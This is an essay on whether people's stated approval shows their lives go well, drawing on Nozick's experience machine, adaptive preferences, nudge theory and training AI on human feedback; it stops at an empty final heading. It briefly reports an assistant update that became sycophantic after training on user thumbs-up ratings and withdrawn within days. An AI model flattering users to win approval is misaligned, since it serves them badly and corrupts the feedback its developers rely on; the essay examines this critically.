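# Can human endorsement certify AI-shaped futures? Evidence from the experience machine and from AI feedback

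## The experience machine and endorsement as an alignment target

If people say they approve of a life an AI system has arranged for them, does their approval show that the life is good for them? An older philosophical version of this question involves the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives a person any experiences they want while they wrongly believe those experiences are real. The question is now practical too. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use standalone AI systems at more than a billion a month. The companies behind those systems decide how they should behave partly based on what people approve of.

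Endorsement is a person's stated approval of an outcome or a way of life. It certifies the outcome if it is sufficient evidence that the outcome is good for the people who approve of it. An alignment target is whatever developers train or design an AI system to bring about. Candidates include user approval and user wellbeing, which is how well users' lives go for them. If endorsement certified wellbeing, developers could aim at approval and count on wellbeing to follow.

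### Nozick's two machines

In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You would actually be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, but you would not know it. You would plug in for life, coming out every two years for ten minutes or ten hours to choose your next two years of experiences from a large library. Other people could plug in too, so you would not need to stay outside to look after them, and Nozick told readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines if everyone did.

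Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. We want to write the novel or make the friend, not just feel as if we had. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. He then imagined two more machines to try to meet such objections. A "transformation machine" would turn you into any sort of person you wished to be, and a "result machine" would produce in the world any result you would have produced. He still found something missing, and what disturbed him most about these machines was "their living of our lives for us". An AI system that runs errands, writes letters and plans careers is much more like the result machine than the tank, because its effects are real.

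Nozick described the machine again in *The Examined Life* (1989) and changed several details. You can now program your experiences for a day, a week, a year or the rest of your life, but he insisted that the question is whether to enter for the rest of your life. There are no scheduled breaks, and once you enter, you forget that you chose to. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply the machines, and everyone else has the same option. He also ruled out comparisons with dire alternatives such as a life of torture. He meant the choice to reveal whether life on the machine would be the best life, or would tie for best.

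The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the 1989 version as the better test, because a reader of the 1974 version might refuse simply on the ground that surfacing every two years would be depressing. That is a complaint about pleasure, and the scenario was supposed to set pleasure against reality. (The encyclopedia describes the 1974 machine as a two-year stay. Nozick's own wording is "for life", with a fresh selection every two years.)

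### What a refusal would show

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain determine a person's wellbeing, so the best life has the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) is explicit that the desires must actually be fulfilled, whether or not the person feels that they are. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person in their own right, not merely because she enjoys or wants them.

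Nozick's scenario primarily challenges hedonism. If only the feel of a life matters, a machine that supplies the best feelings supplies the best life. A desire theorist can say that a woman who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating one, and an objective-list theorist can say that she has no friends in the machine. But desire theories also face some difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some people do want to plug in, and on a standard desire theory they would be better off in the machine.

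One deductive argument against hedonism jumps from what people value to what is valuable, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. It starts from the idea that most of us would refuse to enter the experience machine. It then reasons that most reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, so reality is good for people in itself, so hedonism is false. This is a bad argument because what most people value may not be good for everyone. Most people value wealth, for example, but it does not follow that someone who is indifferent to wealth is making a mistake.

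The better argument against hedonism is an inference to the best explanation. People decline the machine even though it offers them more pleasure, so contact with reality seems to matter to them apart from the pleasure it brings. On this argument, the best explanation for why it matters to so many people is that it really is good for them, apart from that pleasure. Hedonism is incompatible with this, so we should reject hedonism.

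The strength of such an inference depends on how plausible the rival explanations are, and there are several. Readers may worry that the machine will break down, whatever the story says. They may be thinking of their duties to their families, or fear that someone whose memory the machine has altered would no longer be them. They may just dislike leaving the life they already have. Hedonists argue that people get more pleasure from reading, games and friendship if they believe these things are worthwhile apart from pleasure, so hedonism itself can explain both that belief and our aversion to the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the hedonists' strongest line of reply.

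One way to choose between these explanations is to change the starting point. Suppose you are already on the machine and someone offers to unplug you. If people refused the original offer because they value reality, they should favour reality again, provided the new scenario involves about the same trade-off between pleasure and reality. Answers to this scenario have been unstable, so the inference from the original refusals is much less secure than it seemed when textbooks treated it as a decisive objection.

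Nozick's argument and the case for training AI on approval both draw conclusions about what is good for people from what they accept or refuse. But Nozick did not think that our approval makes a thing good. He wrote that connection to actuality matters "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it matters. In his most telling example, a man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children, but never learns that critics mock him, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. If asked, he would presumably approve warmly of his life, but few of us would want that life for our own children.

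### How approval becomes a training signal

Developers turn approval into a training signal through a process usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They start with a language model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on examples of good responses. Then people compare two responses to the same prompt, or rate a single response. A separate preference model learns from these judgements to predict which response people would prefer. The assistant writes new responses, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely.

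The procedure rests on an assumption about human choice, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, spell out and criticise. On the most common model, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. For two responses A and B with utilities u(A) and u(B), this works out as:

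P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

The parameter β measures how reliably people pick the better option. At zero they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the option with the higher utility. When β is 1, a response that is one point better wins about 73 per cent of the time, and a response two points better wins about 88 per cent. Developers who fit a preference model work backwards from the choices to the scores that would make those choices most probable.

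The formula allows for random errors but has no term for consistent bias. Suppose raters see pairs of equally useful replies and pick the more flattering one 73 per cent of the time. The fitted model will then score the flattering reply one point higher, just as it would score the more accurate reply if raters had favoured accuracy at that rate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects and anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary starting value on a later judgement) among the systematic departures from rational choice that such models leave out. Training therefore treats effects of how a question was asked as if they were preferences. I take this to be the main technical reason why the instability of approval matters for AI.

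Approval is also only one signal among several. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rates responses during training on whether they are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written specification, as well as on whether users like them. In April 2025, it released an update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a further signal. It withdrew the update within days, since users sometimes approve of responses that serve them badly. OpenAI considers approval again before release, when it has a small group of users try the new model and looks at their ratings, their choices between responses and how much they use it.

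Much of the remaining guidance comes from written specifications. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a public document that the company trains its models towards and evaluates them against, which includes a commitment to optimise for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Anthropic has a comparable document for its assistant, Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude itself uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, so some of the feedback based on it comes from AI.

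These documents leave the question about endorsement open. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to serve people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and they define acceptable reliance on Claude as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Laukkonen and colleagues argue that preferences need not match flourishing, but they still want users to choose the goals that a system helps them pursue. Both groups are right to worry about paternalism, because a developer who sets people's approval aside has to find another way to decide what is good for them.

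### Approval before, during and after

A person can endorse an outcome before it happens, while she is living with it, or afterwards, and she knows different things at each point. Beforehand she can still weigh the alternatives, but she is guessing at what the outcome will be like. While she is living with it, she knows what it is like, but it may also be shaping her judgement. Afterwards she has seen some of the consequences, but she may also have adjusted her wants to fit the options she has. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences.

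In Nozick's 1974 scenario, someone who leaves the tank after two years has lived the life and knows it was an illusion, so she draws on both when deciding whether to go back in. No one in the 1989 version is ever in that position, because the person chooses before living the life and no longer remembers the choice while living it.

Users mostly rate AI responses in the middle of the experience, often seconds after reading them. They also rate single replies, and liking a reply is very different from endorsing a way of life, even if thousands of replies end up shaping one. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI admitted to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is the same kind of evidence collected later.

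### Two conditions for a certificate

An endorsement can certify that a life is good for someone only if it meets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, it rises when her life gets better for her and falls when it gets worse. Under the frame condition, it stays the same when only the frame changes. A frame is a feature of how someone presents a choice, such as the wording or the default, that leaves the options as they were. A bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilos meets the frame condition but gives no information about your weight. A scale that responds to both your weight and the colour of the tiles is only slightly more useful.

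The frame condition is easier to test than tracking, because a researcher only has to present the same choice in two ways and compare the answers. To test tracking, she needs a measure of wellbeing other than approval, and hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists will disagree about what to measure.

Suppose Ines has moved to a new city for work and knows almost nobody there. A company offers her an AI companion, a chatbot designed for ongoing, friendly conversation. Before she tries it, a researcher asks whether she would like something to talk to whenever she feels lonely, and she says yes. She might have said no if the researcher had asked whether she would like to spend her evenings talking to software, even though the product and the hours are the same. If she would have, her advance approval fails the frame condition.

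After three months, she gives a thumbs-up to most of the companion's replies, especially the sympathetic ones. The company learns from these ratings that she liked the replies, but not whether the conversations are helping her settle in or taking the place of people she would otherwise have met.

A year after she started, Ines says she is glad to have the companion and would not give it up. Suppose the year could have gone in two ways. In one, the companion encourages her to join a choir and she makes friends there. In the other, it never raises the subject and she stays at home. If she would say she was equally glad in both, her approval doesn't depend on whether she made friends. An objective-list theorist counts friendship as part of her wellbeing, and so does a desire theorist if she wanted friends. A hedonist would ask how the two years felt before agreeing that either was worse.

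The researcher could also test the frame condition at this point by asking Ines whether she wants to cancel her subscription, or by telling her that it ends tonight and asking whether she wants to renew. If renewing takes no more money or effort than staying subscribed, the options are identical, and a different choice between the two versions would show that the default influenced her.

Comparing Ines's answer after a year with her answer at the start is harder. By then she has a history with the companion, and losing it might hurt her in a way that never having had it would not. If she was doubtful at first and is now enthusiastic, a defender of endorsement can fairly say that she has learned what the companion is worth to her, while a critic can say that she has got used to it. In a similar case, where a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Askell and colleagues suggest that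 Claude provide the support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of it. A developer would have to guess or ask whether Ines would, on reflection, endorse her reliance, and her answer could still depend on when and how the developer asked.

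## Philosophical arguments about whether endorsement makes a life good

Suppose the developer asks Ines whether she endorses relying on her companion, and after a week's thought she says yes. How much her answer matters depends on how endorsement relates to a good life. On one view, a good life consists in getting what you want. On others, her approval is only one part of a good life, or it is testimony that could be mistaken. A strict hedonist would treat it only as evidence of how she feels.

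### Why take people's word for it?

Ines is an adult with her own idea of a good evening. Someone who rearranges her evenings because he thinks he knows better what is good for her treats her as a case to manage, and she could reasonably resent that even if he were right. She also knows things he doesn't. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, identify both respect and this kind of self-knowledge as reasons for judging laws by whether they make people better off in their own view.

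Anyone who overrules Ines also has to take a side in the unsettled dispute over what wellbeing is. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that you cannot call a choice flawed without some standard of correctness. An obvious candidate is what the person would want if she reasoned without errors, but behavioural economists have found that people often have no stable ranking of their options even when those errors are set aside. In *Behavioral welfare economics* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends humility and a working presumption in favour of respecting people's choices.

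The worry about paternalism is partly about power. If a company is allowed to discount its users' complaints on the grounds that it understands their wellbeing better than they do, it can discount any complaint it likes.

Even committed paternalists rely on endorsement for this reason. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend nudges, such as reminders and defaults, which steer people without removing any of their options. Their test for a good nudge is whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein explains that they meant the test to constrain paternalism rather than deny it. He compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which finds a better route than you would but leaves the destination to you. One of his examples is Edna, a professor who has long thought that joining her university's retirement plan would be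 a terrific idea but has never got round to it. When the university starts to enrol its staff automatically, she stays in and is very glad.

An expert on wellbeing seems to have little useful to add to Edna's verdict, since she wanted the pension before the nudge and still wants it afterwards. Sunstein thinks such cases are common, and that many people would also welcome help with self-control. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent agreed that they had some problem with self-control.

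Respect for people's choices, their inside knowledge of their own lives, and the lack of a neutral judge are good reasons for letting people run their own lives. They are weaker reasons for thinking that a life goes well whenever the person living it approves. A doctor can consistently respect a patient's refusal of treatment while believing it is a terrible mistake, because respecting the refusal only requires her to accept that the decision is the patient's to make. Inside knowledge does bear on wellbeing, but it only shows that people are usually right about themselves. The lack of a neutral judge is a problem for every theory of wellbeing, including the contested theory that whatever a person approves of is good for them.

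### Four views of what endorsement does

Simple desire satisfactionism is the theory most favorable to endorsement. On this version of the desire theory, getting what you actually want is good for you, however you came to want it. If Ines wants evenings with the companion and gets them, they are good for her.

But even on this theory her approval is not enough, because someone like Nozick's deceived husband can approve of a life in which he does not get what he wants. Endorsement can certify a life only if the theory is true, the person knows the relevant facts, and she reports her wants accurately.

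Ronald Dworkin held that endorsement is necessary for a good life but not sufficient, a view that philosophers call the endorsement constraint. In *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990), he argued that endorsement is part of what makes a thing good for you at all, rather than something that adds value to what is already good for you. On this view, a religious life that you never come to value contributes nothing to how well your life goes. Will Kymlicka argued similarly in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) that nobody's life goes better because others run it from the outside on values the person rejects. For example, forcing an atheist to kneel probably does not give him whatever is good about prayer.

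Dworkin held that if the people who changed your life also weakened your ability to think critically about the change, your approval would not show that they had improved your life. This matters a lot for Ines because she does some of her thinking about the companion in conversation with it.

T. M. Wilkinson replied in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (2003). The constraint looks too strong as a claim about every good. A depressed father may see no value in his children's affection, yet it still seems to be one of the good things in his life. Relief from pain also seems to be good whatever a person's attitude to it, though prayer may need the right attitude. The constraint also rules out less paternalism than it seems to, because many paternalistic laws aim to prevent harms that their targets already dread. For example, a driver who resents his seat belt still doesn't want a head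 injury. Dworkin's defenders could restrict the constraint to activities whose value depends on taking part wholeheartedly. That version is much more plausible, but it makes endorsement a condition on only some of the goods in a life, so a developer would still need to find out about the rest.

A third view is that endorsement is fallible evidence of wellbeing. Sunstein officially holds this view, arguing that welfare is the goal and that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect way to find out whether a nudge has increased it. The view is compatible with almost any theory of wellbeing, which is a large part of its appeal.

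Hedonists and objective-list theorists deny that endorsing a life can by itself make it good. For a hedonist, a monk's miserable life is bad even if he approves of it, though any pleasure he takes in approving counts in its favour. An objective-list theorist says that friendship is good for Ines whether or not she rates it highly. Both may still ask people what they think of their lives, since people tend to notice when they are in pain or have no friends, but they can set the answers aside if other evidence conflicts with them.

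### Someone who wants only what the machine supplies

Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine against hedonism and let desire theorists off. Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that this is unfair. If the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, they say, it is a serious problem for desire satisfactionism too. One of their two objections closely follows the familiar one against hedonism. To run an objection of that kind, we need a person whose desires the machine can satisfy, so imagine someone who wants the experience of having friends and does not care whether the friends exist. The argument then goes roughly like this:

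1. If simple desire satisfactionism is true, a life that fully satisfies a person's desires is the best life for her.
2. The machine would fully satisfy this person's desires.
3. So if the theory is true, life in the machine is the best life for her.
4. Life in the machine is not the best life for her.
5. So the theory is false.

The obvious reply is to deny the fourth premise. Most of us want real friends, and when we picture this woman in the tank, we may be pitying her for lacking something we want but she doesn't. *Desire-fulfilment theory* by Fletcher describes this general strategy for answering counterexamples, in which the desire theorist admits that the theory has the surprising implication but denies that anything is wrong with it. I think the reply is respectable, but a hedonist can also say that our reluctance to plug in reflects what we happen to want. A desire theorist who dismisses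 the intuition here can't then rely on it to refute hedonism, which is the conditional Lowe and Stenberg set out to defend.

Baber (2008) argues in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed* that the thought experiment presupposes a desire-satisfaction view, because only someone who already thinks that preferences determine wellbeing should accept its terms. On her account, no pattern of answers could support any theory of wellbeing, including the desire-satisfaction view. Her objection seems right about arguments that move straight from what people choose to what is good for them. It is less convincing against an inference to the best explanation, which treats the choices only as evidence.

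Philosophers have also imagined the reverse of the experience machine, a device that leaves the world alone and rewrites your desires so that you want whatever happens. Afterwards you approve of everything and have no reason to act. A simple desire theorist seems forced to say that your life is now going very well, unless she can explain why installed desires count for less than the ones you had before.

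*Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, by Heathwood, discusses the ordinary version of the difficulty, in which desires change by themselves. If I want pushpin (a children's game) today but will want poetry for the rest of my life, giving me pushpin permanently does not benefit me. Some philosophers respond by counting only the desires we would have if we were better informed or more rational. Heathwood calls this the "deus ex machina" of the literature and doubts that it helps, since a fully informed person could change her mind too.

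### Adaptive preferences

People can come to want what they have without a brain-altering device. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster took his title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster was worried about how such preferences are caused, because the fox's preference adjusts to what is possible without the fox noticing or intending it. He contrasted this with deliberately training yourself to want what you can have, which a sensible person might do, and with learning. If you prefer the city after living there because you have learned what it offers, moving to the country should not reverse your preference. If it does, habit is a better explanation for the preference than knowledge.

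Martha Nussbaum illustrated the problem in *Women and Human Development* (2000) with women she had met in India. Vasanti stayed for years with an abusive husband and thought of the abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma carried bricks for less pay than men received and saw no point in protesting. Nussbaum concluded that preferences formed under such conditions are a poor guide to what people are owed, and she proposed a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and integrity, that every society should secure.

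The argument against endorsement being sufficient for a good life is that people who have adapted to deprivation often accept it even though it is bad for them, so acceptance does not show that a life is good. A desire theorist can answer that these people also had other desires, for safety or rest, that their circumstances frustrated every day. That is often true, and it lets the theory explain many of the cases. But stated acceptance still can't certify that a life is good, because a researcher who recorded only that acceptance would have missed the other desires.

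Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is a useful corrective to careless uses of this argument. Khader agrees that some preferences are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing and would change under better conditions. But she warns development workers against treating people with such preferences as if they could not think for themselves. A woman who accepts an unfair bargain may see perfectly well that it is unfair and accept it because the alternatives are worse. She endorses the bargain as the best of her options without endorsing the conditions that limit her to them. And if an outsider diagnoses a damaged preference whenever he dislikes someone's choice, his diagnosis can't be refuted.

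When Ines says she would not give up the companion, she may have lost interest in meeting people, or she may be making a sensible choice between the companion and silence. In the second case, the remedy is to give her more options, and nobody has to tell her she is wrong. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites the economist Amartya Sen for the same concern in a survey of AI training methods, noting that preferences may have adapted to constrained circumstances and that data about choices will not necessarily reveal the constraints.

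### "I'll be glad I did it"

The approvals discussed so far were suspect because something was wrong with people's circumstances or desires. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that approval can mislead even when it is reasonable. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) starts with a case where such reasoning works. Harman is deciding whether to go to a film or work on a paper, realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. We often reason this way, and it usually leads to good decisions.

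Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She knows that motherhood will be harder at her age, and that having a child now will probably keep her from getting a good education and a more fulfilling career. She also knows that if she has the child, she will love him and won't wish she had waited. So she reasons that she should have the child because she'll be glad she did.

Almost everyone thinks that this is bad reasoning, but it is surprisingly difficult to say why. Her prediction is correct. Nobody will have drugged or deceived her, so her gladness won't rest on a mistake. To get from the prediction to the conclusion, she needs something like the principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires:

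A person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will not then be in a worse position to know or evaluate the facts.

The principle about desires sounds plausible because a similar principle about beliefs does. If you know that tomorrow, with at least as much evidence, you will reasonably be confident that it is going to rain, you may as well be confident today. Applied to a girl who has already decided to conceive, the principle about desires implies that she should prefer conceiving now to waiting. But she should prefer to wait, so some part of the argument must be wrong.

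Harman holds that the mother's later preference is reasonable, not the product of judgement warped by love, and I think she is right. The mother may see clearly that things would have been better overall if she had waited and had a different child, and still not wish her son away. It would be odd to call that a failure of reason. She has the same information as when she made the decision, but now she loves her son. A belief should match the facts, and whether it rained doesn't depend on when you ask, but reasonable preferences depend partly on our attachments, which change as we live. So Harman rejects the principle and accepts both that the girl had reason to wait and that, as a mother, she is reasonably glad she didn't.

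A quicker objection to the girl's reasoning is that she would be glad either way. If she waits, she will have a different child in her twenties and be glad she waited for him. Harman accepts that this shows the reasoning has gone wrong, but denies that it fully explains why. When we would be happy with either of two choices, we often conclude that both are reasonable. The girl can't conclude that, because having a baby now would still be unreasonable.

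Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the baby, she will find the thought of his not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will feel the milder satisfaction of having been prudent. She would therefore approve more strongly of the worse choice, which should trouble anyone who plans to compare life arrangements by how enthusiastically people rate them.

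The mother herself can believe that waiting would have been better and still be glad of what she did, so a defender of endorsement can't dismiss that belief as an outsider's judgment. She can honestly hold both attitudes because being glad of a choice is different from thinking it turned out for the best. If endorsement means being glad, it doesn't certify even that she herself thinks things turned out for the best.

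Harman's treatment of a second case is more controversial. The hearing parents of a deaf baby decide against a cochlear implant because they will later love the deaf adult he becomes and be glad of their choice. Harman thinks their later gladness is reasonable but the choice is wrong, because being deaf is worse than being hearing. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, agrees that the parents' reasoning is bad but sees too little support for the claim that being deaf is worse, which many deaf people reject. Howard prefers an example from the journalist A. J. Liebling, in which nobody thinks the son's gratitude justified what his father did. An old clown from a famous circus family recalled fondly that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically.

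Howard argues that the mistake is to consider only one future. Anyone deciding for others should ask what those people would think in every relevant future, including the ones the decision would rule out. If the father had left his son's legs unharmed, the son would presumably not have complained. I think this is the most useful practical lesson in the debate, and it applies to the two versions of Ines's year. If she would be equally glad with or without the choir, her gladness is no reason for the company to have kept quiet about it.

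Harman concludes that gladness about a choice is still ordinarily a good reason to think the choice was right, although certain facts can defeat that reason. Her examples include gladness that is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, comes from attachment to someone, or comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last two seem hard to avoid for someone who has spent a year confiding in an AI companion.

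It is less clear how far the argument reaches beyond love. In another of Harman's cases, a civilian foresees that joining the army reserves will make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and that she will come to value these changes. Harman thinks that this foresight is no reason to join either, though she admits that the case is less intuitive. When the philosopher Philip Pettit suggested that she had refuted the principle only where love is involved, she replied that once the general principle has failed, we have no reason to believe a restricted version. Her reply doesn't quite settle the matter, because a restricted version could have its own support, for example if the recruit would learn something in the army about the value of discipline.

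### When the nudge creates the judge

Edna wanted a pension before her university enrolled her in one, but Sunstein admits that his test has trouble with people who had no settled preference beforehand. One of his examples is Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited coverage. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with better coverage, she would have liked that one and not wanted to switch either. Another example is Thomas, who is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, but not if the doctor stresses what he could lose by going ahead. He is content with his decision in both cases.

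Mary and Thomas will judge themselves better off whatever the people around them do, so those people can't use these judgements to decide what to do. Sunstein accepts this, and thinks that choosing between Mary's plans requires either "at least some kind of welfarist analysis" or looking at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. Mary's endorsement fails the frame condition because it follows the default. Both plans may still be fine for her, in which case her approval would be accurate each time but useless for ranking them.

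The economist Robert Sugden, whose criticism of the test started this exchange, was not satisfied with the answer. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes his objection that if Thomas is happy either way, then any nudge that changes his decision counts as making him better off by his own lights. Sugden thinks the doctor directed Thomas's attention to some of the considerations, and did not change his preferences as Sunstein supposes. If he is right, Thomas may stop being content if someone mentions the other considerations.

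The problem gets worse when the choice is a major one. In a 2025 article, the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein argue that Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" standard is indeterminate for decisions involving transformative experiences, which change what a person values. The standard relies on a person's verdict after the intervention, but some interventions change the values she uses to reach it. In some of those cases, she would have been just as content with the alternative and the values that came with it, so her contentment can't show which life was better for her.

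In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that the test sometimes gives the wrong answer rather than no answer. In his example, he prefers to remain child-free, but the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child, his values change, and he is sincerely glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, although the government pushed him towards something he did not want, knowing that the push would make him want it. Pettigrew notes that the test is essentially Harman's reasoning in the third person, with "she'll be glad we did it" in place of "I'll be glad I did it".

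The natural repair is to ask people both before and after. That blocks the adoption nudge, but Pettigrew thinks it still lets bad cases through. In a shorter version of his argument, *Nudging for Changing Selves*, he imagines someone who values parenthood highly now and a child-free life only slightly less. If she has a child, she will come to value parenthood far less than she does today, and a child-free life less still. Some invented numbers make the structure easier to see:

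| | Value she puts on parenthood | Value she puts on a child-free life |
|---|---|---|
| Now, and later if she stays child-free | 10 | 9 |
| Later, if she becomes a parent | 3 | 1 |

She prefers parenthood before and after, so a nudge towards it passes both times. But she ends up in a life she values at 3, when she could have had one she would have gone on valuing at 9. The example assumes that we can compare how much she values her life before and after the change, and a sceptic could object to that. Still, people do say that their whole life has gone flat, and we seem to understand them.

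Sunstein's test of approval after the fact can still rule out some arrangements, but it can't settle the choice among those that remain. He describes Gretchen, who used to enjoy high-calorie meals at work and now enjoys salad because her employer moved the salads to the front. If she hated the salad, the redesign would fail. Sunstein is uneasy about going further, and quotes the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where Winston Smith has come to love Big Brother.

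### Standards in place of preferences

These weaknesses may be a reason for developers to aim at something other than approval, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue they should. They criticise a cluster of assumptions they call preferentism, one of which is that a system is aligned with a person when it does as much as possible to satisfy her preferences. They object that treating preferences as a fixed score to maximise assumes that preferences are static, complete, and independent of context and other people. When a person's preferences change or differ between settings, it is unclear what aligning a system with them would mean.

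They also deny that preferences are basic. On their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and some values can't be measured on a single scale. Ines may care about both independence and company without having an exchange rate between them. If a rater must pick one of two replies, her choice produces a ranking even if she had none in mind.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also raise a technical difficulty from work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018). In the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(βU(c)). Reversing the signs of both β and the utility U leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because (−β)(−U(c)) equals βU(c). The data are therefore equally consistent with a woman who usually picks what she values and a woman with the opposite values who usually picks what she values least. Developers exclude the second, implausible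 explanation by assuming that β is positive, but no number of observed choices could establish this assumption about how choice relates to value. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that a general preference for simpler explanations does not reliably solve the problem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose normative standards that fit a system's social role. A narrow tool should meet the criteria for its task, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. We already judge people this way. A good accountant does not simply do whatever pleases the client, and we don't need a complete theory of the client's wellbeing to say so. For a companion like Ines's, the standard might include mentioning the choir. The people with a stake in a system would negotiate and agree on its standards, which would vary between systems.

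Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present all this as a research agenda and do not claim a decisive argument for any single thesis. In a brief, Li is sympathetic to their proposal and applies it to hospitals, where nurses may focus on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis. If developers pool the preferences of both groups, they can overlook what each role requires. Li also cautions that when groups negotiate, those with weaker institutions may work out and communicate their values less effectively, so a participatory process could deepen the inequalities it was supposed to correct.

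The proposal also relies on endorsement, though at a different point, because agreeing on a standard is a form of approval. If lonely people, their families and the companies had all agreed on rules for AI companions, that agreement would give the rules much stronger support than a user's late-night thumbs-up could. Somebody would still have to draft the question that the parties answered and decide which rules would apply if they failed to agree.

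## Surveys that start people inside the machine

Whoever writes a question about how people should live also chooses which life they start from. Nozick asked his readers to imagine leaving reality for the machine, so their refusal may show only that they don't want to give up the life they have. To check this, other philosophers have asked people to imagine that they are already inside the machine.

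In *Mental Statism and the Experience Machine* (1994), Adam Kolber asked whether you would get off a machine you were already on. You would lose a lot of pleasure by leaving, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so the trade between pleasure and reality is about the same as in Nozick's scenario. So whether you start on or off the machine, you should choose reality if you care more about it, and the machine if you care more about the extra pleasure. If someone refuses to get on and also refuses to get off, neither priority can explain both answers.

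### The reversal test

Philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord later turned reversal into a general method for detecting status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. The main example that Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, use is a safe and affordable genetic technique for raising human intelligence. Many people expect the results to be bad overall. They worry that cleverer people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons, or that only the rich would benefit. The test then has four steps:

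1. Someone judges that raising a certain quantity, here intelligence, would make things worse.
2. Ask her whether lowering it would make things better.
3. If she thinks that lowering it would also make things worse, she is treating the current level as a local optimum, a point from which a small move in either direction is a loss.
4. Ask her why the current level should happen to be at such a point. If she has no good explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

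The test is based on the idea that very few of the many values a quantity can take are local optima. If you found a shower tap in some position and claimed that turning it either way would make the water worse, you would need a reason, such as that the last person who showered likes the same temperature as you.

Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons someone might give for keeping human intelligence at its current level. The first is that evolution may have already set it at the right level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. They answer that large brains used to be a problem because food was scarce and big heads made births dangerous, but many people now have plenty of food and access to caesareans. The second reason is the disruption of the transition, which may be why the United States is right not to adopt the metric system. They reply that the disruption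 of adjusting to greater intelligence would be temporary, while the benefits would be permanent. The third is the risk of unforeseen harm. Bostrom and Ord reply that there may be unforeseen benefits too, and imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, who debate whether to become as intelligent as we are but could hardly have foreseen literature or music.

The last reason comes from the view that we should benefit people who will exist anyway, but we have no general duty to create people with better lives. Bostrom and Ord point out this view still leaves existing people with reasons to enhance themselves. Nearly everyone agrees it would be foolish to make yourself less intelligent by eating lead paint, so anyone who also sees no benefit in becoming a little more intelligent has to explain why.

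They don't think the test always favours change. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings, so it is reasonable to leave height alone. Someone can also pass the test by wanting a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children, and he seems to think parents already have too much.

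### The double reversal test

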